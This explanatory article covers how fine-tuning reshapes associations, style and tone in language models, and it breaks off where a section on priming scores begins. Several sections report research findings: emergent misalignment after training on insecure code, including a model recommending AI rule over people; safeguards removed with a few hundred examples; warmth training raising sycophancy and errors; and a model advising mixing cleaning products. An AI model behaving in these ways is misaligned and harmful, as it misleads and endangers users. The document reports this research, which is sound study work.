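# How fine-tuning data reshapes conceptual associations and tone in large language models

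## What fine-tuning changes in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word by training on an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to fit it to a particular job, such as answering medical questions or writing in a company's house style. This dataset is usually tiny compared with the original text, but it can cause side effects, which are changes outside the subject or task of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure program code and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In a milder case, a model trained on archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth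 century.

### Predicting the next word

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every word that might follow a given text. After "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the system draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. (It actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but in English they are mostly whole words.) It answers questions the same way, since an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Any change in how a model answers is therefore a change in these probabilities.

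The network arrives at them in two steps. It computes a score $z$ for each word, and a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If only "brown" and "vermilion" could follow the prompt "The colour of polluted water is", with scores of 2 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If training then raised vermilion's score by 1, its probability would rise to 0.27 and brown's would fall to 0.73, even though brown's score had not changed.

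The program divides every score by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 therefore doubles the gap between the two words' scores and raises the probability of brown from 0.88 to 0.98 in the unchanged model. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely word.

### Weights, activations and one training step

A neural network computes the scores. It consists of many simple units that multiply their inputs by stored numbers called weights. The open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion trainable numbers, nearly all of them weights. Each word of the prompt enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that transform it. The vectors computed along the way are called activations. They depend on the prompt, while the weights stay fixed as the model answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same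 prompt can produce different activations afterwards.

Activations are hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time, and researchers interpret each feature by finding the texts that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these interpretations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it harder to judge how well the method works.

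Training changes the weights in small steps. The program shows the model a text, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that really came next, and computes a loss, which is large when the model gave that word a low probability. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and the program moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

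$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) shows that, for the usual loss, the gradient with respect to each word's score is the word's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for the others. Less probable text therefore changes the model more. If the model gave "vermilion" a probability of 0.12 and "brown" 0.88, the gap is 0.88 when the training text continues with "vermilion". When it continues with "brown", the gap is 0.12 and the push is about a seventh as strong.

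None of this would disturb other subjects if each subject had weights of its own, but subjects share them. Imagine a network that describes each prompt, in its last layer, with three activations:

| Prompt | Activations | Overlap with the joy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "The colour of joy is" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| "The colour of polluted water is" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| "My sister works as a" | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

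The leading 1 in a prompt's activations means that the prompt calls for a colour. A word's score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the word's weight for it. The overlap between two prompts is the sum of the products of their corresponding activations. Suppose brown and vermilion start with scores of 2 and 0 on both colour prompts, and the model takes one training step, with a learning rate of 0.5, on a text in which "vermilion" follows "The colour of joy is". The step adds 0.44 to vermilion's weights for the first two activations and subtracts 0.44 from brown's. Vermilion's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.44 on the joy prompt, as intended. It also rises from 0.12 to 0.25 on the polluted-water prompt, although no training text mentioned water. The prompt about the sister shares no activation with the joy prompt, so its scores don't change.

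Ren's general formula has the same shape. After one step on a training example $x_u$ with the correct answer $y_u$, the change in the model's log-probabilities on some other example $x_o$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

$G$ is the gap between prediction and target on the training example. $K$ measures how strongly the two examples pull on the same weights, and the overlap in the table is a small example of it. $A$ adjusts for what the model already predicts on $x_o$. The approximation holds for small steps. In Ren's example, one update on a picture of a 4 made a network that reads handwritten digits more likely to answer "4" for a picture of a 9 as well, but hardly affected its answer for a 0. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the analysis to language models.

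In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an invented passage that links joy to the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin. They call this effect priming, meaning that a newly learned word becomes more probable in contexts where it does not belong. Priming was much weaker, but still present, when they tested keywords on prompts from another theme, such as a colour word on prompts about countries or jobs. Real activations therefore do not separate subjects as cleanly as the toy ones do.

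### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the size of the dataset

Full fine-tuning lets each step change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a grid of weights $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns becomes

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

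where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The number $r$, the rank, is small. Full fine-tuning trains $mn$ numbers per grid and LoRA only $r(m+n)$; for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 32, that is 262,144 in place of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, and taking the addition away restores it. That is a convenience for anyone who has to compare the two.

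The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA's small addition to a model has correspondingly small side effects. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which LoRA shifted word probabilities less than full fine-tuning did, but also finds LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA usually damaged a model's earlier abilities less, but damaged them more with some choices of $\alpha$ and learning rate, at nearly the same accuracy on the task itself. Task accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what else changed in the model. Domingues and colleagues add that emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour seen after training on insecure code, has appeared even with LoRA additions of rank 1. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA learns the task as well as full fine-tuning does on small and medium-sized datasets. Its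 best learning rate is about ten times higher, so someone who switches methods but keeps the old rate also changes how far that rate is from the best one.

The number of times a model sees a text during training also matters. Each time is called an exposure, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Over three epochs, a sentence that occurs four times in the dataset gets twelve exposures, while a sentence that occurs once gets three. Published experiments differ widely in how often they repeat texts. Domingues and colleagues trained for a single epoch, whereas Sun and colleagues included the same passage in 20 to 40 consecutive updates, each using eight texts.

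A small fine-tuning dataset contains anywhere from tens of examples to a few thousand. Ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, uses tens or hundreds of thousands, according to Jurafsky and Martin. A few hundred can be enough to change a model's behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards, and another in which 340 examples removed GPT-4's.

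### Associations, topic, style, tone and persona

Researchers who write that fine-tuning has created an "association" may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that word probabilities have changed, so that "vermilion" is more likely after a prompt about colour. Sometimes they mean that the model's vectors for two concepts are now closer together, usually as measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. And sometimes they mean a change in behaviour, as when a model that has learned to write insecure code also starts to recommend that AI should rule over people.

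A model's activations can change without affecting its next-word predictions, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training data can also pass on behaviour even when a search for suspicious words would find nothing. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed its preferences to another through training data whose meaning was unrelated to them, though only when the two models shared the same starting weights.

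Four more terms describe what an answer is like. Suppose someone asks a model how to stop a dripping tap. The topic is plumbing. Style is the text's structure, diction and register, such as whether it uses numbered steps or a paragraph, and plain words or trade terms. Tone is the attitude the text conveys, which may be warm, formal or crude in either format. A persona is a consistent character that a model's answers imply, with its own period, views and manner. If the model gives dated advice, such as fitting a leather washer, and its answers on medicine and politics date from the same decade, its persona has changed, and counting words about plumbing would not detect the change.

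### A controlled before-and-after comparison

To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers give the same prompts to the original model and the fine-tuned one. The wording, any hidden instructions placed before the prompt, and the temperature all have to match exactly. Otherwise, a difference in the answers may come from the prompts or from how the words were sampled. One answer per prompt is too few. Domingues and colleagues sampled ten for each free-form prompt, at a temperature of 1.0. Fraser and colleagues ran one safety test five times on the same model, and the results varied enough that they could change a researcher's conclusion.

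Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows which behaviour predates the fine-tuning. The original must be the exact model that fine-tuning started from. If someone fine-tuned a chat model but compared the result with the base model behind it, they would wrongly attribute the effects of instruction tuning to the new dataset.

Almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so comparing the fine-tuned model with the original does not show whether the content of the dataset mattered. Testing that requires a control, which is a second copy of the original fine-tuned with the same settings on neutral data. Suppose 2% of the original's answers have an old-fashioned tone, compared with 5% of the control's and 30% of the fine-tuned model's. Of the increase of 28 percentage points, 3 would have occurred with neutral data, and the content accounts for the other 25.

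The control dataset should have as many examples as the dataset under study, so that both models undergo the same number of updates. Its answers should also be about as long, because a model trained on short answers tends to give short answers, which have less room for a stray word or a hostile remark. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. This rules out the prompts and fine-tuning itself as explanations, though using the same prompts does not ensure that the answers are equally long.

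Fine-tuning on seemingly neutral data can also make a model less safe. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca, general-purpose collections of questions and answers, with the safety-related items removed. In every case, the models complied with many more harmful requests than before. The researchers then had one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the same questions and trained it on those. Harmful compliance rose far less, and with the Dolly questions it fell after the first epoch. The mechanics of training were the same, so the unfamiliar content or format of the human-written answers caused most of the original increase. A control model trained on neutral text from another source is therefore also changed by that text. Training a model on its own answers comes closer to isolating the effect of the fine-tuning procedure.

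Domingues and colleagues exclude two kinds of answer that can inflate the count of side effects. They drop prompts that share the training data's domain. For example, asking a model trained on insecure code for malicious software tests it on the subject it was trained on. They also score each answer for coherence and leave out the incoherent ones, because a model broken by training will produce all kinds of strange text.

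Fine-tuning the same model on the same data can produce different behavior depending on the random seed, a number that fixes the computer's chance choices. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed affects the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly with five seeds, changing nothing else. After four epochs, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. A nine-point difference between two datasets, each tested with one training run, may therefore come from the seed alone. Drawing more answers does not help, because it only measures the same trained model more precisely. The seed also affects ordinary test scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a variance of 12.83 in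 accuracy across five seeds on COPA, a reasoning task, which is a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

Domingues and colleagues used one seed throughout. Giving the control the same seed removes one source of difference within each pair, but doesn't show how much the result would change with a different seed. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a small experiment on GPT-2 with five seeds. Training meant to strengthen a grammatical preference shifted the study's measure by an average of 0.73 (standard deviation 0.07), compared with 0.03 (standard deviation 0.03) for the control. The smallest shift in a trained run was 0.66 and the largest in a control run was 0.06, so any single pair of runs would have led to the same conclusion.

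## Measuring shifts in topic, style and tone

Fine-tuning a model on medical abstracts may teach it some medicine. It may also make the model more likely to bring up medicine unprompted and to write in the style of a journal article whatever the subject. All three changes can add medical and academic words to its answers, so a word count cannot tell them apart. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) separated them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to two versions of the same document.

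### The likelihood-ratio method

The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to its words, each in the light of the words before it. It is negative, and closer to zero for more probable text. Zhang and Wu assume that the probability of a document $x$ splits roughly into three factors:

$$p(x) \approx p(\text{topic})\; p(\text{facts} \mid \text{topic})\; p(\text{style} \mid \text{topic})$$

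If two documents share their topic and facts, the first two factors cancel when one probability is divided by the other, and the ratio of the two styles remains. A single pair may be untypical, so the method averages over $N$ pairs:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^A) - \log p(x_i^B)\right]$$

Here $x_i^A$ might be the academic version of document $i$ and $x_i^B$ the casual one. The effect of fine-tuning is $R$ under the fine-tuned model minus $R$ under the original. The same formula measures a shift in topic or facts if the two versions differ only in that respect. Zhang and Wu count tone as part of style, so a move from academic to casual writing changes both tone and style.

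Suppose one pair of documents gets these log-likelihoods:

| Version | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | −300 | −280 |
| Casual | −310 | −305 |
| Log ratio | 10 | 25 |

Both versions became more likely, but the log-probability of the academic one rose by 20 and that of the casual one by only 5, so the log ratio rose by 15. The odds of academic over casual therefore grew by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million. This factor is so large because it covers the whole passage. If the passage has 150 words, the shift is 0.1 per word, so each word of the academic version gained about 10% on average relative to its casual counterpart. Someone who scored only the casual version would miss this shift and might wrongly conclude from its gain that the model had become more likely to write casually.

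Rewrites often differ in length, and each extra token lowers a text's total log-likelihood because its probability is below one. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes most of this effect. The method also requires the model's probability for every token of a text the model did not generate. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open-weight model, but many commercial services do not provide them.

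Documents that differ in only one respect are rare, so Zhang and Wu had ChatGPT write them. They took 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and 1,000 pages from C4, a large collection of web text. For each abstract, ChatGPT wrote one version on an unrelated topic, one with the medical terms scrambled so that the facts were wrong, one in casual prose and one as rap. For each web page, it wrote one version on a biomedical topic, one in an academic style and one with scrambled facts. Human annotators checked 100 rewrites of each kind and judged that 93 to 100 of them fully followed the instructions.

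The ratio is not zero before training. Zhang and Wu give the perplexity of each set of texts under the unmodified 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2: 5.66 for the abstracts, 6.20 for the casual versions and 9.04 for the versions on other topics. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so the difference between the logarithms of two perplexities gives the log ratio per token. The original model therefore assigned higher probability to the real abstracts, by a log ratio of 0.09 per token over the casual versions and 0.47 over the versions on other topics.

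### How topic, style and facts change during training

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2 on up to a million PubMed abstracts. The ratios for topic and style shifted strongly towards biomedical and academic text, and most grew by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of abstracts. The shift away from rap was larger than the shift away from casual prose, which is closer to the training style. The ratio of true to scrambled facts also rose, but more slowly.

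To measure how much each factor contributed to the overall change in loss, Zhang and Wu switched between versions of the texts one factor at a time. Topic and style accounted for most of the fall in loss on PubMed and most of the rise on C4. A lower loss on medical text is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned medicine. Training on a million abstracts raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six biology and medicine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 47.1% to 48.7%.

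The shift was strongest in the first ten tokens of a document, where the models learned it from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. These opening words determine what kind of text follows, so a model that starts without any context will quickly adopt the training topic and style. The activations at these positions also contain readable traces of the training subject. After about the hundredth token, the shift per token was much weaker, but it kept growing with more data, and it can add up to more because there are many more of these tokens. For example, a shift of 0.3 per token over the first ten tokens would total 3, while a shift of 0.02 per token over the next 300 would total 6. Reporting the two ranges separately is useful because the first matters most for open prompts and the second for continuing a text that already has a topic and style.

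Zhang and Wu trained on each abstract as a separate sequence, so the first position was always the opening of an abstract, but the pattern is not limited to that arrangement. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful answers. It compared their word probabilities on competition mathematics with those of the original models. The differences were again largest near the start of the response, shrank through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses, however, had large differences scattered throughout.

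Changing topic and style also took very few trainable parameters. LoRA at rank 1, which trained 0.04% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model, shifted them about as much as full fine-tuning did. But models learned facts from large datasets less well at low ranks. Choosing a small LoRA to limit side effects could therefore backfire, because the model would still change style but learn fewer facts.

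A higher learning rate enlarged the shifts in topic and style, with no sign of levelling off, but did not increase the learning of facts. It also lowered MMLU scores more. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.6% on the full benchmark without worked examples. After training on a million abstracts, it scored 42.2% with a learning rate of 0.000003 and 37.3% with a rate of 0.00002.

The researchers repeated part of the work with court opinions and with customer reviews of car products. Topic shifted strongly with both datasets. Style shifted less with the reviews, whose style varies widely, so a dataset with a uniform style probably shifts style more than a mixed one of the same size.

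### Where content and style run together

Zhang and Wu acknowledge that the three-way split is an approximation. Technical terms are part of both a text's content and its style. Changing the topic also changes the facts, and sometimes their plausibility. In one of their examples, ChatGPT turned an abstract about vaccination in kidney-transplant patients into one about painting, in which 31 artists counted as "pre-immunized to grayscale". A model could give this text a low probability because it is not about medicine, or because it makes no sense. Subtracting the original model's ratio removes any effect of the nonsense that stays constant during training, but not any increase in that effect. Learning medical facts also makes the real abstracts more likely, which raises the topic ratio even if the model is no more likely to choose medical topics.

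A reader can check for this by inspecting a sample of pairs and using more than one rewrite. If the model shifts toward academic text relative to each of casual prose, rap and a plain-language summary, one rewriting prompt is unlikely to explain the shift. Using two different models to write the versions would also help, because all of Zhang and Wu's rewrites share ChatGPT's typical phrasing.

Learning a style can itself change which answer a model gives. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified classifier that chooses among several ways of expressing each of two answers. Suppose the correct answer is no, and the model gives "no" and "incorrect" a score of 1.2 each, and "yes" and "correct" a score of 1.0 each. It picks the highest score, so it answers correctly. Now suppose that earlier training examples, all accurate, favored "yes"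 over "correct" whenever the answer was yes. If learning this preference also raises "yes" by 0.5 and lowers "correct" by 0.5 on the present prompt, "yes" has the highest score, 1.5, and the model answers wrongly, even though the average score of the two affirmative words has not changed.

The proof requires that the examples favour one wording more strongly for one answer than for the other, and that the new prompts differ on average from a neutral centre. Under the same conditions, training that rewards any correct wording equally caused no errors. The model is far simpler than a language model, and the proof shows only that the mechanism is possible. Still, the result undermines the assumption that researchers can measure style and facts separately and then add up the results.

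### Later findings on forgetting and mixed data

Developers often mix general text into fine-tuning data to reduce side effects. Zhang and Wu mixed Wikipedia text with the abstracts, which reduced the shifts in topic and style only modestly. They concluded that removing most of the shift might take so much general text that training would become too expensive to be worthwhile.

Later studies are more favourable to mixing. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, including PubMed abstracts. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the general text that the models had originally learned from, and found that making this text just 1% of the fine-tuning mixture prevented most of it. Their formula for the loss on general text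 after fine-tuning is

$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of general text. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. For PubMed abstracts, $B$ is 523 and $\alpha$ is 0.78, so raising $p$ from zero to 1% shrinks the middle term to about 24% of its former size.

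Mixing in general text may also improve performance on the target task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that general text made small models use their target data up to 1.87 times as efficiently. In Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, it improved web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. These gains can therefore justify the extra training that worried Zhang and Wu, especially when the original model was trained on little text of the target kind.

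None of this shows that mixing removes a shift in style. In the worked example, the casual version became more likely after fine-tuning, so the model would have improved on a test of forgetting that used casual text, even though the log ratio moved by 15 towards academic writing. A model can have a low loss on general text and still have a strong new preference for the training style, so someone who has mixed in 1% of general text still needs to compute the ratio.

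The finding on learning rates has fared similarly. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, confirm that lower rates reduce forgetting, though they need more training steps to reach the same result. With general text in the mixture, a high rate caused little forgetting. The text need not come from the original training data, which companies rarely publish, because the model can generate it. The best method in their experiments penalised the model for changing its word probabilities on such text:

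$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for describing computer hardware, the penalty almost eliminated the loss of general knowledge. Ordinary training on general text from another source made the model forget more than mixing in no general text, perhaps because it had to learn that unfamiliar text as well.

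Zhang and Wu's account of facts changing slowly and steadily also has exceptions. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model started learning about new individuals, its recall of those it already knew collapsed within a few hundred steps. In a similar experiment with small models and synthetic facts, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that recall collapsed and then returned as training on the new facts continued. Fine-tuning had shifted the representations of all the old facts together, so the model temporarily could not recall them even though they had not been erased. Both experiments tested recall of particular facts, whereas Zhang and Wu averaged over whole documents, and a smooth average could conceal a temporary collapse. Testing recall at several points in training would reveal such a collapse.

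### Training a model to sound warm

Tone is harder to isolate than academic style because people who want to be kind change what they say as well as how they say it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether the same happens in language models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

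They measured warmth with another likelihood ratio, called SocioT Warmth. Instead of comparing two versions of a text, it compares the probabilities of one text after two openings:

$$W(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \log p(x \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

The full metric uses four warm figures (friend, lover, mentor and idol) and four cold ones (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator). The small model GPT-2 computes the probabilities for every answer, so the method also works on models whose own probabilities are hidden. Warmth rose sharply over the first two epochs and then levelled off, and human raters agreed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

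Tone scores overlap. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that, in the answers it examined, a human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with social closeness, 0.45 with warmth and −0.80 with status. Training that raises one of these scores will often change the others, so a single score cannot show which quality a reader would notice.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared each original model with its version after two epochs. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions:

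| Questions | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 4.9 |

Error rates on plain questions, which originally ranged from 4% to 35%, rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user proposed a wrong answer. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

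Several checks support the view that warmth caused the errors. Most of the warm models did as well as before on MMLU and on school mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so damaged safeguards are an unlikely explanation. As a control, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, unemotional and direct style and fine-tuned three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself make the models unreliable.

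The cold control is weaker for GPT-4o than for the open models. Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a lower learning rate for GPT-4o in cold training than in warm training, and Zhang and Wu's results suggest that this alone would produce a smaller shift. The open models had identical settings in both. GPT-4o may also have made some training messages less accurate when it rewrote them to be warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would reveal frequent errors but could miss occasional ones.

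Prompting a model to be warm, without fine-tuning, had weaker and less consistent effects. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that the effect depends on the model and the task. A warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. It raised a Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its accuracy on a medical test. The gain in mathematics probably occurred because the detailed prompt also helped the model to reason. These figures come from prompting, so they do not refute the fine-tuning results. They do suggest testing each kind of task separately, since an average over mathematics and medicine would have hidden both effects.

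### Profane and scatological answers

Companies want their models to sound warm, but train them to avoid some other tones. Two experiments posted on the forum LessWrong tested such tones while keeping the content harmless. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the author asked a model about random Wikipedia topics and had another model add swearing to the answers without changing the facts. Two models screened the results for hostility and other problems, which left about 2,000 examples. The author fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these examples and a control model on the original answers.

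The profane model swore when answering unrelated questions, and its answers were less coherent. An automatic judge rated many of them as misaligned, meaning contrary to human values. The author read the 75 worst-rated answers and found only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. Most of the rest were gruff or crude in ways that fit a person who swears a lot. One received the lowest possible score after asking a bored user, with several obscenities, what exactly was boring.

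The control produced no malicious answers, so the swearing probably caused some harm, though how much is uncertain. The 10 malicious answers came from the worst-rated ones, so dividing by 75 does not give the model's overall rate. The author also knew which model had written them. The control was trained on all the original answers, including those whose profane versions failed the screening, so its training data differed slightly in content as well as tone.

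The other experiment, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, used only 200 examples. Claude wrote short, correct answers on a scatological theme, such as suggesting a litter box to someone with a new cat. After three epochs of fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1-nano answered eight unrelated questions 200 times each. A few answers were harmful, including advice to mix household cleaning products, which can release toxic gas. A control model trained on normal answers to the same training questions gave fewer harmful answers.

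The control is imperfectly matched because the normal answers were more probable to the model before training. Their loss began at about 3 per token, compared with about 6 for the scatological answers, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 5% and 0.25%. Both losses ended near 1. Training on improbable text changes a model more, so the scatological model changed more than the control even though both were trained on the same number of examples. This difference cannot fully explain the harmful effect, however, because a reader of the post found a weaker effect after rewording the scatological answers in mystical language about the unity of all things, even though the starting loss was higher, at about 7.

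Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, pointed out in reply to the post that even fine-tuning on benign data can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on such questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps on harmless text written by people. When effects are this small, chance could easily affect the result of a single control run.

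### Scoring tone with a model judge

Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model score them using a written guide. Simple rules are better when they are enough for the task. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used language-detection software to recognise answers in German and a short program to recognise capital letters. It used model judges only for Shakespearean and poetic writing, and these gave yes-or-no verdicts.

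To measure a shift in tone, the researcher starts with prompts unrelated to the training data. The original model, the fine-tuned model and the control each answer every prompt several times. The researcher removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and gives them to the judge one at a time, with a definition of the tone and an example for each point on the scale. The judge should not know what result the researcher expects. If it compares answers in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

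The judge should rate each quality in a separate question. If "How friendly is this answer?" and "Is this answer correct?" are asked together, a friendly answer may be rated as more accurate than it is. Kinds of harm should also be scored separately. Domingues and colleagues scored eight harmful behaviours, each with its own guide, and found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ in which behaviours produced it.

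A judge that doesn't know which model wrote an answer can still react to its tone. In the profanity experiment, the first judge marked harmless answers down for swearing. Switching to another judge and telling it explicitly that profanity was acceptable reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Researchers can measure this bias directly by adding swearing to harmless answers from the original model, without changing the content, and scoring both versions. If the plain answers average 95 out of 100 for harmlessness and the profane ones 80, about 15 points of any gap between the original and a profane model may come from the judge.

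People should also score a random sample of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Ibrahim and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against human annotations of 470 answers. The sample should be random because checking only the worst-rated answers, as in the profanity experiment, can reveal false alarms but not harmful answers the judge missed.

An average score can hide large changes in a few answers. In the scatological experiment, the judge gave harmfulness scores in steps of 5, and most answers scored exactly 5. If 1% of answers rose from 5 to 80, the average would rise by only 0.75, which is hard to see on a graph. The share of answers above a threshold shows such rare changes better, while an average is more useful when the tone shifts a little in every answer.

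Length distorts both kinds of score. Suppose each sentence from two models has a 2% chance of containing a swear word, but the first model writes five-sentence answers and the second writes twenty-sentence answers. About 10% of the first model's answers will contain a swear word, compared with about 33% of the second's. A judge asked whether each answer contains profanity would find the second model about three times as profane, although the rate per sentence is the same. Counting per sentence, or comparing only answers of similar length, avoids this mistake.

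Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted statistically for answer length. Their warm models wrote 734 characters on average, compared with 877 for the originals, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors. The difference of 143 characters would therefore account for about 0.46 points, and adjusting for length lowered the estimated effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 points to 6.99. Such an adjustment can remove too much. If a warm style makes a model leave out details, the shorter answers are part of the training's effect, and the unadjusted figure describes what users would experience.

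## Measuring new associations between words and contexts

The methods so far score whole texts. But a new association can be as small as one word that has become likely in the wrong contexts, and finding it requires measuring how likely that word is across many prompts. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for the passage linking joy to vermilion and for 1,319 other texts.

### The Outlandish dataset

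They called their dataset Outlandish. Each text, generated with Gemini 1.5 Pro, contains one of twelve keywords:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colours | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of eleven categories that run roughly from ordinary to bizarre. The most ordinary texts are true statements, such as one about the degree a teacher needs. Later categories include dull stories, invented archaeological finds and plainly false statements, and the last consists of stories with their words shuffled at random. Each keyword therefore appears in both expected and unexpected contexts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the context from the effect of the word.

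The researchers trained the same starting model separately on each text. Each batch of eight contained the text and seven examples of ordinary instruction data or Wikipedia articles. The researchers then gave the model prompts that were on the keyword's theme but unrelated to the text. In the polluted-water example, the trained model answered that the water is often a muddy brown but can also be vermilion.

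### The priming and memorization scores

The priming score compares the keyword's probability after and before training, averaged over $n$ prompts on the same theme:

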